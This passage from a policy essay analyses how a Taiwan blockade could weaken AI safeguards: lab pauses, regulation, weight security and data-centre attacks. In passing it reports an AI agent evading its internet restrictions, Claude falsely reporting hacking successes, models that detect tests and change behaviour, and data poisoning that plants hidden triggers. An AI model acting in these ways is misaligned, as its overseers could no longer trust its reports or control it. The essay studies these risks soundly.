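Neither company has made its current pause conditional on a rival's pause. That is a change for Anthropic, whose first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the newer promise, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training starts. The critic still believes the delay happened, because Anthropic also disclosed it to investors in October, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But if outsiders can't observe a pause, it could end without their noticing.

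The length of the delay depends on rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a six-week delay could use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. If officials believed during a crisis that the lead was only two months, they would expect the same delay to use up most of it.

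Both companies have also called for limits on the whole industry. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to control the pace of development. Anthropic currently waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

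A law would make it harder for one company to abandon a pause on its own. Until Congress passes such a law, each lab decides for itself whether to show restraint.

### How suspension would happen

A legal exemption would be the most orderly way to suspend a rule, and some exemptions already exist. California's law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Pentagon contract could therefore exempt a lab from some of its duties without a vote by the state legislature or Congress. Congress could go further and override state laws completely. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden much state law, although Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal rules in most areas.

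Presidents have used national security exemptions in peacetime too. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt plants from limits on toxic pollution for up to two years if the technology to comply isn't available and national security requires it. In April 2025 Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal power plants from tighter mercury rules. If Congress wrote a similar waiver into a frontier AI law, a blockade of Taiwan would give a president a far stronger reason to use it than Trump had for the coal plants.

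A lab could also decide that its rivals won't pause. Suppose that in the second week of a blockade, its managers receive a report that a Chinese lab has started a very large training run. They can't check the report, and the Chinese lab won't answer questions. Pausing now looks more dangerous to them than it did a month earlier, although they know no more about their own model's safety. The rival could just as well be American. The leading US labs are a few months apart, so if one resumed training, the others would soon be under pressure to do the same.

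The military might ask for a model before the lab has finished its safety work. The government might not have to compel the lab in the ways the previous section described. Anthropic has paused only general release, which does not include supplying one government customer. OpenAI already gives some customers early access to models that it withholds from the public. Managers could meet an urgent military request while truthfully saying that the public pause was still in force.

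These routes threaten some limits more than others. The illustrative 0.7 chance of failure used earlier seems about right for limits on speed during a long blockade, and too low if American forces were fighting. It is much too high for duties to publish a safety framework or report accidents, which take a lab little time but don't hold back a dangerous model.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some physicists and politicians then called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

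The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, and at the end of October all eight members present opposed a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, and argued that its large stock of atomic bombs would deter the Soviets even if they built the new weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought it could probably detect a test by any country that cheated. In November most of the commissioners also advised against going ahead.

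The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in January that renouncing the bomb would be "foolhardy altruism". On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to study the question. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. He publicly ordered the commission to "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March, after Klaus Fuchs confessed to passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman made the work a matter of the highest urgency.

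Truman asked whether the rival could build the weapon, while his advisers argued mainly about what it would do to the world. A president hearing from AI evaluators during a Taiwan crisis might likewise ask whether a rival could build the same model. If the answer was yes, or even probably, a warning about the model's safety might not change the decision.

Historians still disagree about whether the United States could have safely delayed its work on the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that America's atomic arsenal would have protected it even if it had started a few years later. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right, since a country may be able to wait safely without persuading its rival to wait too.

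The parallel fails in several ways. The advisers were resisting a new programme, whereas AI labs already have rules and pauses that someone would have to lift. The Soviet test showed that a rival had caught up technically, so it resembles a surprising new Chinese model more than a blockade. Truman also had months to decide, and the US had no workable design for a hydrogen bomb until 1951. A frontier model could be ready to use on the day officials asked for it, which would make suspending the rules quicker and leave less time to reverse the decision. Unlike a hydrogen bomb in storage, an AI model can also act by itself, and one with a hidden fault might harm the country that built it before any enemy was involved.

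### Does deregulation make a country safer?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a common belief that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri calls acting on this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it harms the security it is meant to protect.

His first objection is that a lead won by cutting rules doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, because AI methods spread quickly. This is a good argument in peacetime, when a country gives up a lasting rule for a brief advantage, but it is weaker in wartime, because a few months' lead might matter in a short war. Even then, the lead would help only if the armed forces could use the new model before the fighting ended, which is far from certain.

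Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He acknowledges that much of the supporting research concerns environmental regulation. A pollution limit may push a carmaker to invent a better engine, but it is hard to see how a rule meant to slow AI research could speed it up. For pauses, at least, it seems better to accept that safety slows research and ask whether the benefit justifies the delay.

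His remaining argument, and the strongest, is that a race without rules could help terrorists build biological weapons, make cyberattacks easier and lead governments to deploy systems they can't control. These dangers would all remain in a war. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect a race to weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them.

The obvious objection to keeping AI limits in wartime is that a state can't accept limits its rival ignores. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes much of the talk about an AI race but agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports an immediate pause in AI research to seek a deal with China. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. A blockade of Taiwan could make a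 deal impossible to negotiate and push the US into that fallback early.

States have kept some limits in wartime. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, largely because each expected retaliation in kind. That restraint depended on each side being able to see what the other did. A gas attack is obvious within minutes, but a government may not detect a rival's secret training run for months, so fear of retaliation would do much less to prevent one.

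A one-sided limit might also shrink the American lead less than officials fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American progress. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy proven methods and sometimes obtain secrets. If American labs kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have nothing newer to learn from during that time, and the gap might barely change. Limiting American labs' compute would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

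A Taiwan crisis would strengthen this argument in some ways. American labs would probably release less, and the US would start with about seven times China's compute, most of which would keep running. But Chinese spies would have more reason to steal what Chinese labs could no longer copy. The US could probably pause briefly early in a blockade without losing its lead, but a president might not want to rely on peacetime estimates while ships are under fire.

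### Rules the armed forces might keep

Commanders have their own reasons to want some safety rules. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had hardly tested with live warheads because each torpedo was so expensive. It ran too deep and its detonators often failed. Submarine crews complained from the first weeks of the war, and the bureau in charge blamed them. The submariners, whose lives depended on the weapon, became the strongest supporters of testing it. Officers in the Pacific did their own tests, firing torpedoes through a fishing net in Australia in 1942 and at a Hawaiian cliff in 1943. The navy corrected the main faults only that autumn, almost two years after Pearl Harbor.

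Military officers could also support AI testing. They would want to know whether a model follows orders, whether an enemy can trick it with false data and whether it works when communications fail. They would also have good reason to protect its weights. These tests and protections overlap with what safety researchers want, particularly in detecting models that act outside their instructions. A lab would have a better chance of keeping such tests if it argued that a model needs them to be useful to the military.

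Mission tests measure whether a model does its job, so they could miss a model with hidden aims that performs well until it has a reason not to. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. Military urgency can also override rules that officers support. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or use them, but lets the deputy secretary of defense waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the legal review.

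Limits on the pace of research would have the fewest defenders, because commanders would find their benefit hardest to see. Labs could improve their chances of keeping a waiting period by presenting it as a reliability test. A lab that uses a faulty model to build its successor may pass the fault on to every later system, including those the military buys. Officials might accept two weeks of testing for that reason, but they would be much less likely to accept ninety days during a blockade.

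## Espionage and sabotage against frontier labs

A lab that delays releasing a model has to guard it in the meantime. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but other AI secrets have been stolen, and state hackers have carried out many intrusions. A Taiwan crisis would give those hackers more reason to steal models and some reason to damage the ones they couldn't copy.

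### The peacetime record

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own AI company, an intern used Ding's badge to make it look like he was in the office.

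A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice said he had stolen the files for China's benefit (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence was too weak to prove Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

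The case shows that one employee could take a leading company's AI secrets for a year before anyone stopped him. It did not involve model weights, and since the August ruling it no longer counts as proven state espionage.

A break-in at OpenAI is less certain evidence of state espionage. Early in 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual not backed by a foreign government. The public learned of the break-in only from a press report in July 2024.

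State hackers have also entered the networks that data centres depend on. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into energy, water, transport and communications companies and stayed in some of their networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denies involvement, and no court has tested the accusation. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting the previous December, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

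AI models now do some of the hackers' work. In November 2025 Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. Some of the successes Claude reported were false, so the hackers still had to check its results. Anthropic was describing its own product, and some security specialists complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account. China rejected the accusation.

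A rival can also imitate a model without breaking into anything, through distillation. It asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese firms that September. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities but not its weights, and a lab can limit it by closing accounts or keeping a model private. If a lab kept a model private, theft would become the main way to get it.

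### How well labs protect model weights

In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is still the usual yardstick for lab security. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a lab could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
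| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

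RAND thought that level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work with government help.

No frontier lab appears to have published an independent assessment against this scale, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop most thieves but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states or insiders. Its decision in late 2026 to delay pretraining, partly to improve weight security, suggests that its protections were still inadequate for the next model. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September also raises concern, because similar restrictions are supposed to keep stolen weights from leaving, although weight files are so large that they are much harder to slip out than a short message.

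A reasonable guess is that the best-protected labs are near level 3, with some measures from higher levels. They could also become more vulnerable if their defences stay the same. RAND described attackers by the number of skilled people they could assign, and if AI does most of the work, ten people may soon be able to do what used to take a hundred.

The illustrative 0.15 chance of failure in ordinary times therefore looks too low for this safeguard. A leading intelligence service that made one lab's weights its top priority could probably steal them even without a crisis.

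### What a crisis would change

Stolen model weights would be more valuable to China during a blockade. The American lead over Chinese labs is short, so a stolen model would normally soon lose most of its advantage. If chip deliveries stopped and labs withheld new models, it would stay near the frontier for longer. It would also spare China from having to train a comparable model while new chips were scarce. China would still need chips to run the model, and with about a seventh of America's compute, it could run far fewer copies than the United States could.

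In a crisis, a government would have less to lose if it were caught spying on or sabotaging a lab. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support stealing trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Security companies then saw fewer Chinese intrusions against American firms, although the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By 2018, during the two countries' trade dispute, American officials said that China was breaking the agreement. This suggests that governments hold back partly because they have something to lose. In a blockade, with sanctions already in force and most meetings cancelled, Washington would have few further penalties to threaten.

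Hackers could also use access they had gained years before. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. An intelligence service with access to a lab normally keeps it hidden so that it can continue copying the lab's secrets. Disrupting the lab would reveal the access and probably end it. A state that expected a short war might accept that loss, because secrets it obtained a year later would be of little use.

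Theft, tampering, cyber disruption and physical attack would harm a lab in different ways.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | When the lab would notice | How it could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | A working copy of the model | Possibly never | It can't take the copy back |
| Tampering | A rival's model that works badly or has a hidden fault | After months, or never | Find the damage and retrain from a clean point |
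| Cyber disruption | Delay | Usually within hours | Repair systems and restore backups, in days or weeks |
| Physical attack | A longer delay | Immediately | Rebuild, in months or years |

Tampering may be the greatest threat to safety, because the lab might release the damaged model. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It made Iranian uranium centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while showing their operators normal readings, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them before Iran understood the cause. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 doctored documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that larger models needed no more of them than smaller ones. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and they were far smaller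 than frontier models. Nobody has shown publicly that a state has tampered with a frontier model.

Even a false suspicion of tampering could delay a lab. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and during a crisis engineers might spend weeks working out whether a failure was sabotage. Managers under pressure to supply the military might instead skip the investigation.

If failure means the theft of a leading model or serious damage to a lab's work, the illustrative 0.7 seems about right for a blockade that lasts months but is probably too low for a war.

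### The Gulf data centres

Until 2026, military attacks on commercial data centres were mostly hypothetical. In early March, days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain by striking nearby, Fortune (2026) reported. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places.

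Amazon groups its data centres into availability zones meant to back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, so customers' normal recovery plans failed. This was a common-cause failure much like the one at Browns Ferry. The backups would have coped with a fire or a power cut at one site, but the same enemy could reach them all.

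After one zone of its Bahrain cloud region was damaged in March, Amazon began advising customers to move their work elsewhere. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had hit Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes the claim to Iranian state-linked media.

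On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), it was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, neither country had full service back.

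These were general cloud sites whose customers included banks, and no frontier lab is known to have lost a training run. Still, the attacks show that a state at war with the United States may treat an American company's data centres as targets, which was uncertain a year earlier. Iran has since threatened a wider range of targets. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard listed 18 companies as possible targets in March, and that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave money, land or energy to AI firms helping the war against Iran.

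Most of the American compute that China might target is in the continental United States, far beyond the range of cheap drones, and a missile strike there would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. American data centres in allied countries such as Japan would be more exposed. The Gulf customers could rent capacity elsewhere while Amazon looked for replacement equipment, but a lab that lost a large site during a blockade of Taiwan might wait years for new chips.

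### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, treats the vulnerability of data centres as a source of safety. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and if every government knows this, none should start a reckless bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and they think it is already the default situation.

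"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the possible attacks in order of escalation. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then turn to covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks on those sites come next, though the paper predicts they will be unnecessary. The final stage is broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

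Deterrence of this kind needs a clear red line. Barnett and Scher say that a rival must be able to monitor the line, that states must announce it clearly, and that it must relate to what they actually fear. AI development has no moment as easy to recognise as a nuclear test. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes separating ordinary AI services from destabilising projects, above all those in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. The distinction is sensible, but labs may move from one to the other gradually. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI, so two governments could easily disagree about when assistance had become automation.

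States must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is fairly easy, because one undiscovered flaw in a phone or an office chat program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They add that the threat of sabotage would give each government a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. But spying works only while security is poor. Barnett and Scher write that deterrence would require a narrow range of security, in which labs can keep weights from criminals and terrorists but a rival government can still watch and sabotage them. Any lab that reached RAND's security level 5 would be above that range.

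Sabotage also might not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a programme, and a lab with good backups might lose only weeks of work. If cyber defences became strong enough, missiles would be the only option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more favourable to deterrence than most critics, but in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warn that relying on missile threats alone would be dangerously unstable.

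To reduce the risk of escalation, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree in advance on what each step up means, improve their cyber weapons so that they don't need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. It also recommends that they promise not to fortify those sites, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 to keep each side vulnerable. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argued that deterrence was still the best option. They may be right that the alternatives are no safer. But most of these measures need official talks of the kind that a Taiwan crisis would stop, and the United States and China had agreed on none of them by December 2026.

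### Deterrence during a war

MAIM was designed for a tense peace and depends on each side being able to recognise an attack as a limited response to a dangerous AI project. During a war, a power failure at an American data centre could be an attempt to stop a training run, an attack on military computing or the wider economy, or an accident. The US government would have to choose a response before it knew the cause.

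It would also be harder to separate acceptable AI projects from destabilising ones. A lab that supplied the military would run wartime models and train new ones in the same buildings, so China would have an ordinary military reason to attack a site whether or not the AI there was dangerous. The threat of a wider conflict is supposed to deter states from escalating, but it would deter them much less once fighting had begun.

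Secret sabotage could help start a war. Rendall and colleagues note that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had been compromised, and that both sides could go to war believing they would probably win. If Chinese leaders thought they had secretly crippled American military AI, they might take a risk over Taiwan that they would otherwise avoid.

However, countries at war don't always attack every target they can reach. During the Korean War, the United States officially kept its bombers out of Manchuria, although enemy aircraft flew from bases there, and China didn't attack American bases in Japan. Both governments wanted to confine the war to Korea. Nuclear weapons would give Washington and Beijing an even stronger reason to spare each other's territory, where most of their large data centres are.

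That restraint would hold best if neither government thought AI would decide the war. If leaders came to think it would during the fighting, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on data centres and chip plants, and even assassinations. In a limited war, the most likely outcomes seem to be physical attacks on data centres in allied countries and cyberattacks on those in the United States and China. The two sides would then be sabotaging each other without the deterrence that was meant to prevent it. This might slow AI development, but there would be no agreement about what the labs could do afterwards.

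### What defence would cost

Physical protection is expensive. EnterpriseAM's analysts list nets and jamming equipment among the cheaper defences against drones, and interceptor missiles and underground sites among the more expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a large project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Another option is to spread computers over many sites, which EnterpriseAM reports the Emirates are considering for a planned AI campus near Abu Dhabi. However, this would give thieves more staff and network links to target.

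Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI labs shouldn't try to keep out a superpower's spies. By their account, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and forcing out everyone who couldn't get a security clearance would send those people's skills abroad. The remaining staff might have to move to an isolated site, which a rival could easily take as a sign that the United States was making a secret bid for dominance. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Their argument about staff is strong, but in a crisis that level of security would leave the newest models exposed to the adversary most likely to want them.

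Allies could lose access too. Britain sent scientists to the Manhattan Project and expected to go on sharing its results. In 1946, after a Soviet spy ring was exposed in Canada, Congress passed a law that ended nearly all sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. The British built their own bomb by 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. A similar law for AI would shut out the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and might push allies to build riskier systems of their own.

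Restricting access to models is especially likely to hamper safety researchers, because some of their most useful work needs deep access. Looking for hidden aims, for example, can involve examining a model's weights directly. A lab that simply reduced the number of people with such access would probably drop the outsiders who check its product before the engineers who build it.

Labs could avoid some of this by treating weights and ideas differently. Very few people need to copy the weights, so a lab can make copying them extremely difficult without dismissing anyone, and can let outside researchers study the model on the lab's own guarded machines. Ideas are harder to contain because employees carry them in their heads and need to discuss them to do their jobs. Ding took designs and software, which hundreds of engineers may have had good reason to read. If a lab tried to protect all such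 material as strictly as its weights, it would lose many of its foreign staff and most of its outside critics, and a patient intelligence service might still get the material.

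## How the five failures combine

Besides giving China a copy, the theft of a model would give officials a new reason to shut outsiders out of the labs and make it harder for managers to defend a pause. Other failures would have side effects too, and a few might reduce the danger. Much depends on timing, because the safeguards would fail and recover at different speeds.

### A blockade over two years

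Suppose China's navy and air force close Taiwan's ports and airports, Washington responds with sanctions, and the two militaries avoid sustained fighting. Nobody knows how long Taiwan could hold out. In the comments on McGuire and Ottinger's forecast, McGuire guessed between six months and two years. In this example, the blockade lasts ten months.

Chip exports and scheduled government talks would stop in the first week, but little else would change that quickly. Data centres would keep running, and chips that had already left Taiwan would keep arriving. Evaluators could still enter the labs, state safety laws would still apply, and Chinese and American scientists could still call each other. Hackers who already had access to a lab might act at once, before its security team went on alert. Some companies might reconsider their pauses, but ending a pause in the first week would make little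 difference by the second.

Taiwan's electricity supply would largely determine what happened next. *Lights Out?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on 26 wargames of a blockade. In most cases, the island's natural gas ran out within 10 days, according to Taiwan News, and without resupply its oil and coal lasted between 7 and 20 weeks. CSIS's *Report Launch* projects the effects of a blockade that lets nothing through. By week eight, electricity output falls to 20% of normal if Taiwan has moved from coal and nuclear power towards gas and renewables, and to 80% if it has built up stocks and prepared its economy. At 20%, all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

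Domino Theory describes a more hopeful model, in which renewables and stored fuel provide about a third of Taiwan's usual electricity over a whole year. The model assumes that Taiwan meets its 2027 energy targets, and its author thinks wartime demand could fall by 70%. Chip plants could keep running on that much power only if the government gave them priority over almost all other users.

By the third month, the plants might be idle or on rationed power, and all five safeguards would be under strain. Labs would know that few new chips were coming. Defence contracts from the first weeks would have become classified projects, and few evaluators would be cleared to see them. The two governments would probably have missed a round of AI talks, and some labs would have restarted work they had paused. An intelligence service that began an operation in the first week might have gained access to a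 lab's weights, possibly without anyone noticing.

Once the blockade ended, talks and chip shipments could resume fairly soon. The presidents might meet within weeks to settle the terms, although regular defence talks took more than a year to restart after several earlier crises. Installed compute would be about half its normal trend level and would recover as the factories did. Secrecy would probably last longer, because officials rarely have a strong reason to lift it. The national emergency Truman declared in December 1950, during the Korean War, stayed in force until 1978. The theft of model weights could not be undone, though the stolen weights would lose value as newer models appeared.

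Labs might therefore receive their first large deliveries of new chips while evaluators still lacked access and talks had barely restarted. This could make the second year more dangerous for AI safety than the first week, even after the warships had left.

### How one failure leads to another

Suppose a lab finds an intruder on its network in the second month of the crisis. The intruder might be copying the model weights, preparing to sabotage a training run or only looking around. If the two governments were talking, Washington could demand an explanation and threaten to withhold something Beijing wanted. Without talks, officials would have to plan for the worst. The loss of talks probably makes only a small difference here, because Americans would doubt a Chinese denial even in peacetime.

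A spying scandal doesn't have to end talks, either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the November summit went ahead after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said the presidents didn't discuss it. But both leaders wanted that summit to succeed, and they would be much less likely to want that during a blockade.

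There is better historical evidence that theft leads to secrecy. Congress cut Britain off from atomic information after the Canadian spy ring came to light, and the Cox report ended the American laboratories' exchanges with China. Most of the people who lost access had stolen nothing. Safety evaluators could likewise lose access after a theft of model weights, even if the thief was an engineer rather than an evaluator.

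Secrecy then weakens restraint, because a lab that can't see its rivals has no evidence that they are behind or careful. In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs helped correct the mistake, and by September 1961 they thought the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better evidence doesn't guarantee restraint. A similar mistake about AI could last longer. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

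A chip shortage would raise the stakes of all these disputes, because anyone who gave up chips, whether for a safety test or a military project, couldn't count on replacing them.

Allies would face similar choices. In Bloomberg's war scenario, first-year output falls by 6.6% in the United States, 10.9% in the European Union, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea (Insurance Journal). The countries that help the United States control chips would therefore suffer more than it would. Some might keep scarce equipment for themselves, or want to resume sales to China as soon as the fighting stopped.

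Losing contact could also make the crisis worse. No Cold War proxy conflict grew into a war between the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) credits communication between the two sides, hours to make decisions, some distance between the powers and their allies, and a shared understanding of what might start a nuclear war. It doesn't take the outcome as a sign that the risk was low. A blockade would interrupt communication, and military AI could shorten the time for decisions. CSIS also warns that the pressure to escalate in a blockade is hard to contain. If the blockade became a war, every safeguard would be more likely to fail.

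The two-state formula leaves out these links, but an example with invented numbers shows how they matter. Suppose a major theft has a 70% chance of happening in a crisis, and oversight fails 85% of the time after a theft and 35% of the time without one. Oversight then fails 70% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35). Security and oversight both fail in about 60% of crises, compared with 49% if they were independent. The chance that both hold also rises, from 9% to about 20%. A lab that prevented the theft would therefore also help protect its evaluators' access.

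### Effects that could reduce the danger

The best argument that a blockade might help AI safety is that it would make large training runs harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, observes that as of mid-2025, more capable and therefore more hazardous models needed larger training runs. It proposes legal caps on the size of those runs. A blockade would limit compute in every country that relies on Taiwanese chips, without requiring a treaty, inspectors or trust.

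Some forecasters also expect a shortage to matter more than a wartime surge in military research. In a small play-money market called *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, traders gave an 18% chance that a war would bring human-level AI sooner. That is weak evidence, but it agrees with the compute calculations.

However, a chip shortage is less precise than a cap, which forbids the largest training runs. A lab in a blockade could still give all its chips to its most dangerous project and stop everything else.

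The effect on the American lead is also disputed. In a footnote, McGuire mentions a "repugnant silver lining" to a longer war over Taiwan. If the fighting kept China from capturing TSMC's plants intact, it might set back chipmaking under Chinese control by a decade and give Western labs time to develop AI safely. A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues nearly the opposite. If the United States lost its Taiwanese supply and China caught up in compute, neither country's leading lab could risk slowing down to fix a model that had developed the wrong aims. On the 2026 figures, China would still be far behind after a year without Taiwanese production, so this worry applies mainly to a much longer disruption.

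Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any advantage from AI short-lived. If both governments believed that, the risk of theft would give them less reason to rush, though they might just spend more on guarding their secrets.

A frightening crisis might also make a later agreement easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. China fears what might come next and threatens war if American development continues. To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also get access to older models or a share of the economic gains. Leaders who had come that close to war might accept inspections they would refuse in calmer times. The agreements that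 followed the Cuban missile crisis are a partial precedent.

But the crisis in that story is about AI, so an agreement to slow AI down resolves it. A blockade over Taiwan's status would more likely end with a deal about Taiwan. A later agreement also couldn't undo a theft or a reckless deployment during the crisis. A shortage could delay dangerous AI, while the failures would make people less careful with the models they already had. A long enough delay might outweigh a short lapse in care, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to be confident.

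### McGuire's estimate of the added risk

McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* puts a number on part of this problem. McGuire, who did the analysis, estimates that an invasion would add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that AI or a biological disaster kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100:

10% × 40% × 75% × 65% × 33% ≈ 0.64%

| Factor | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
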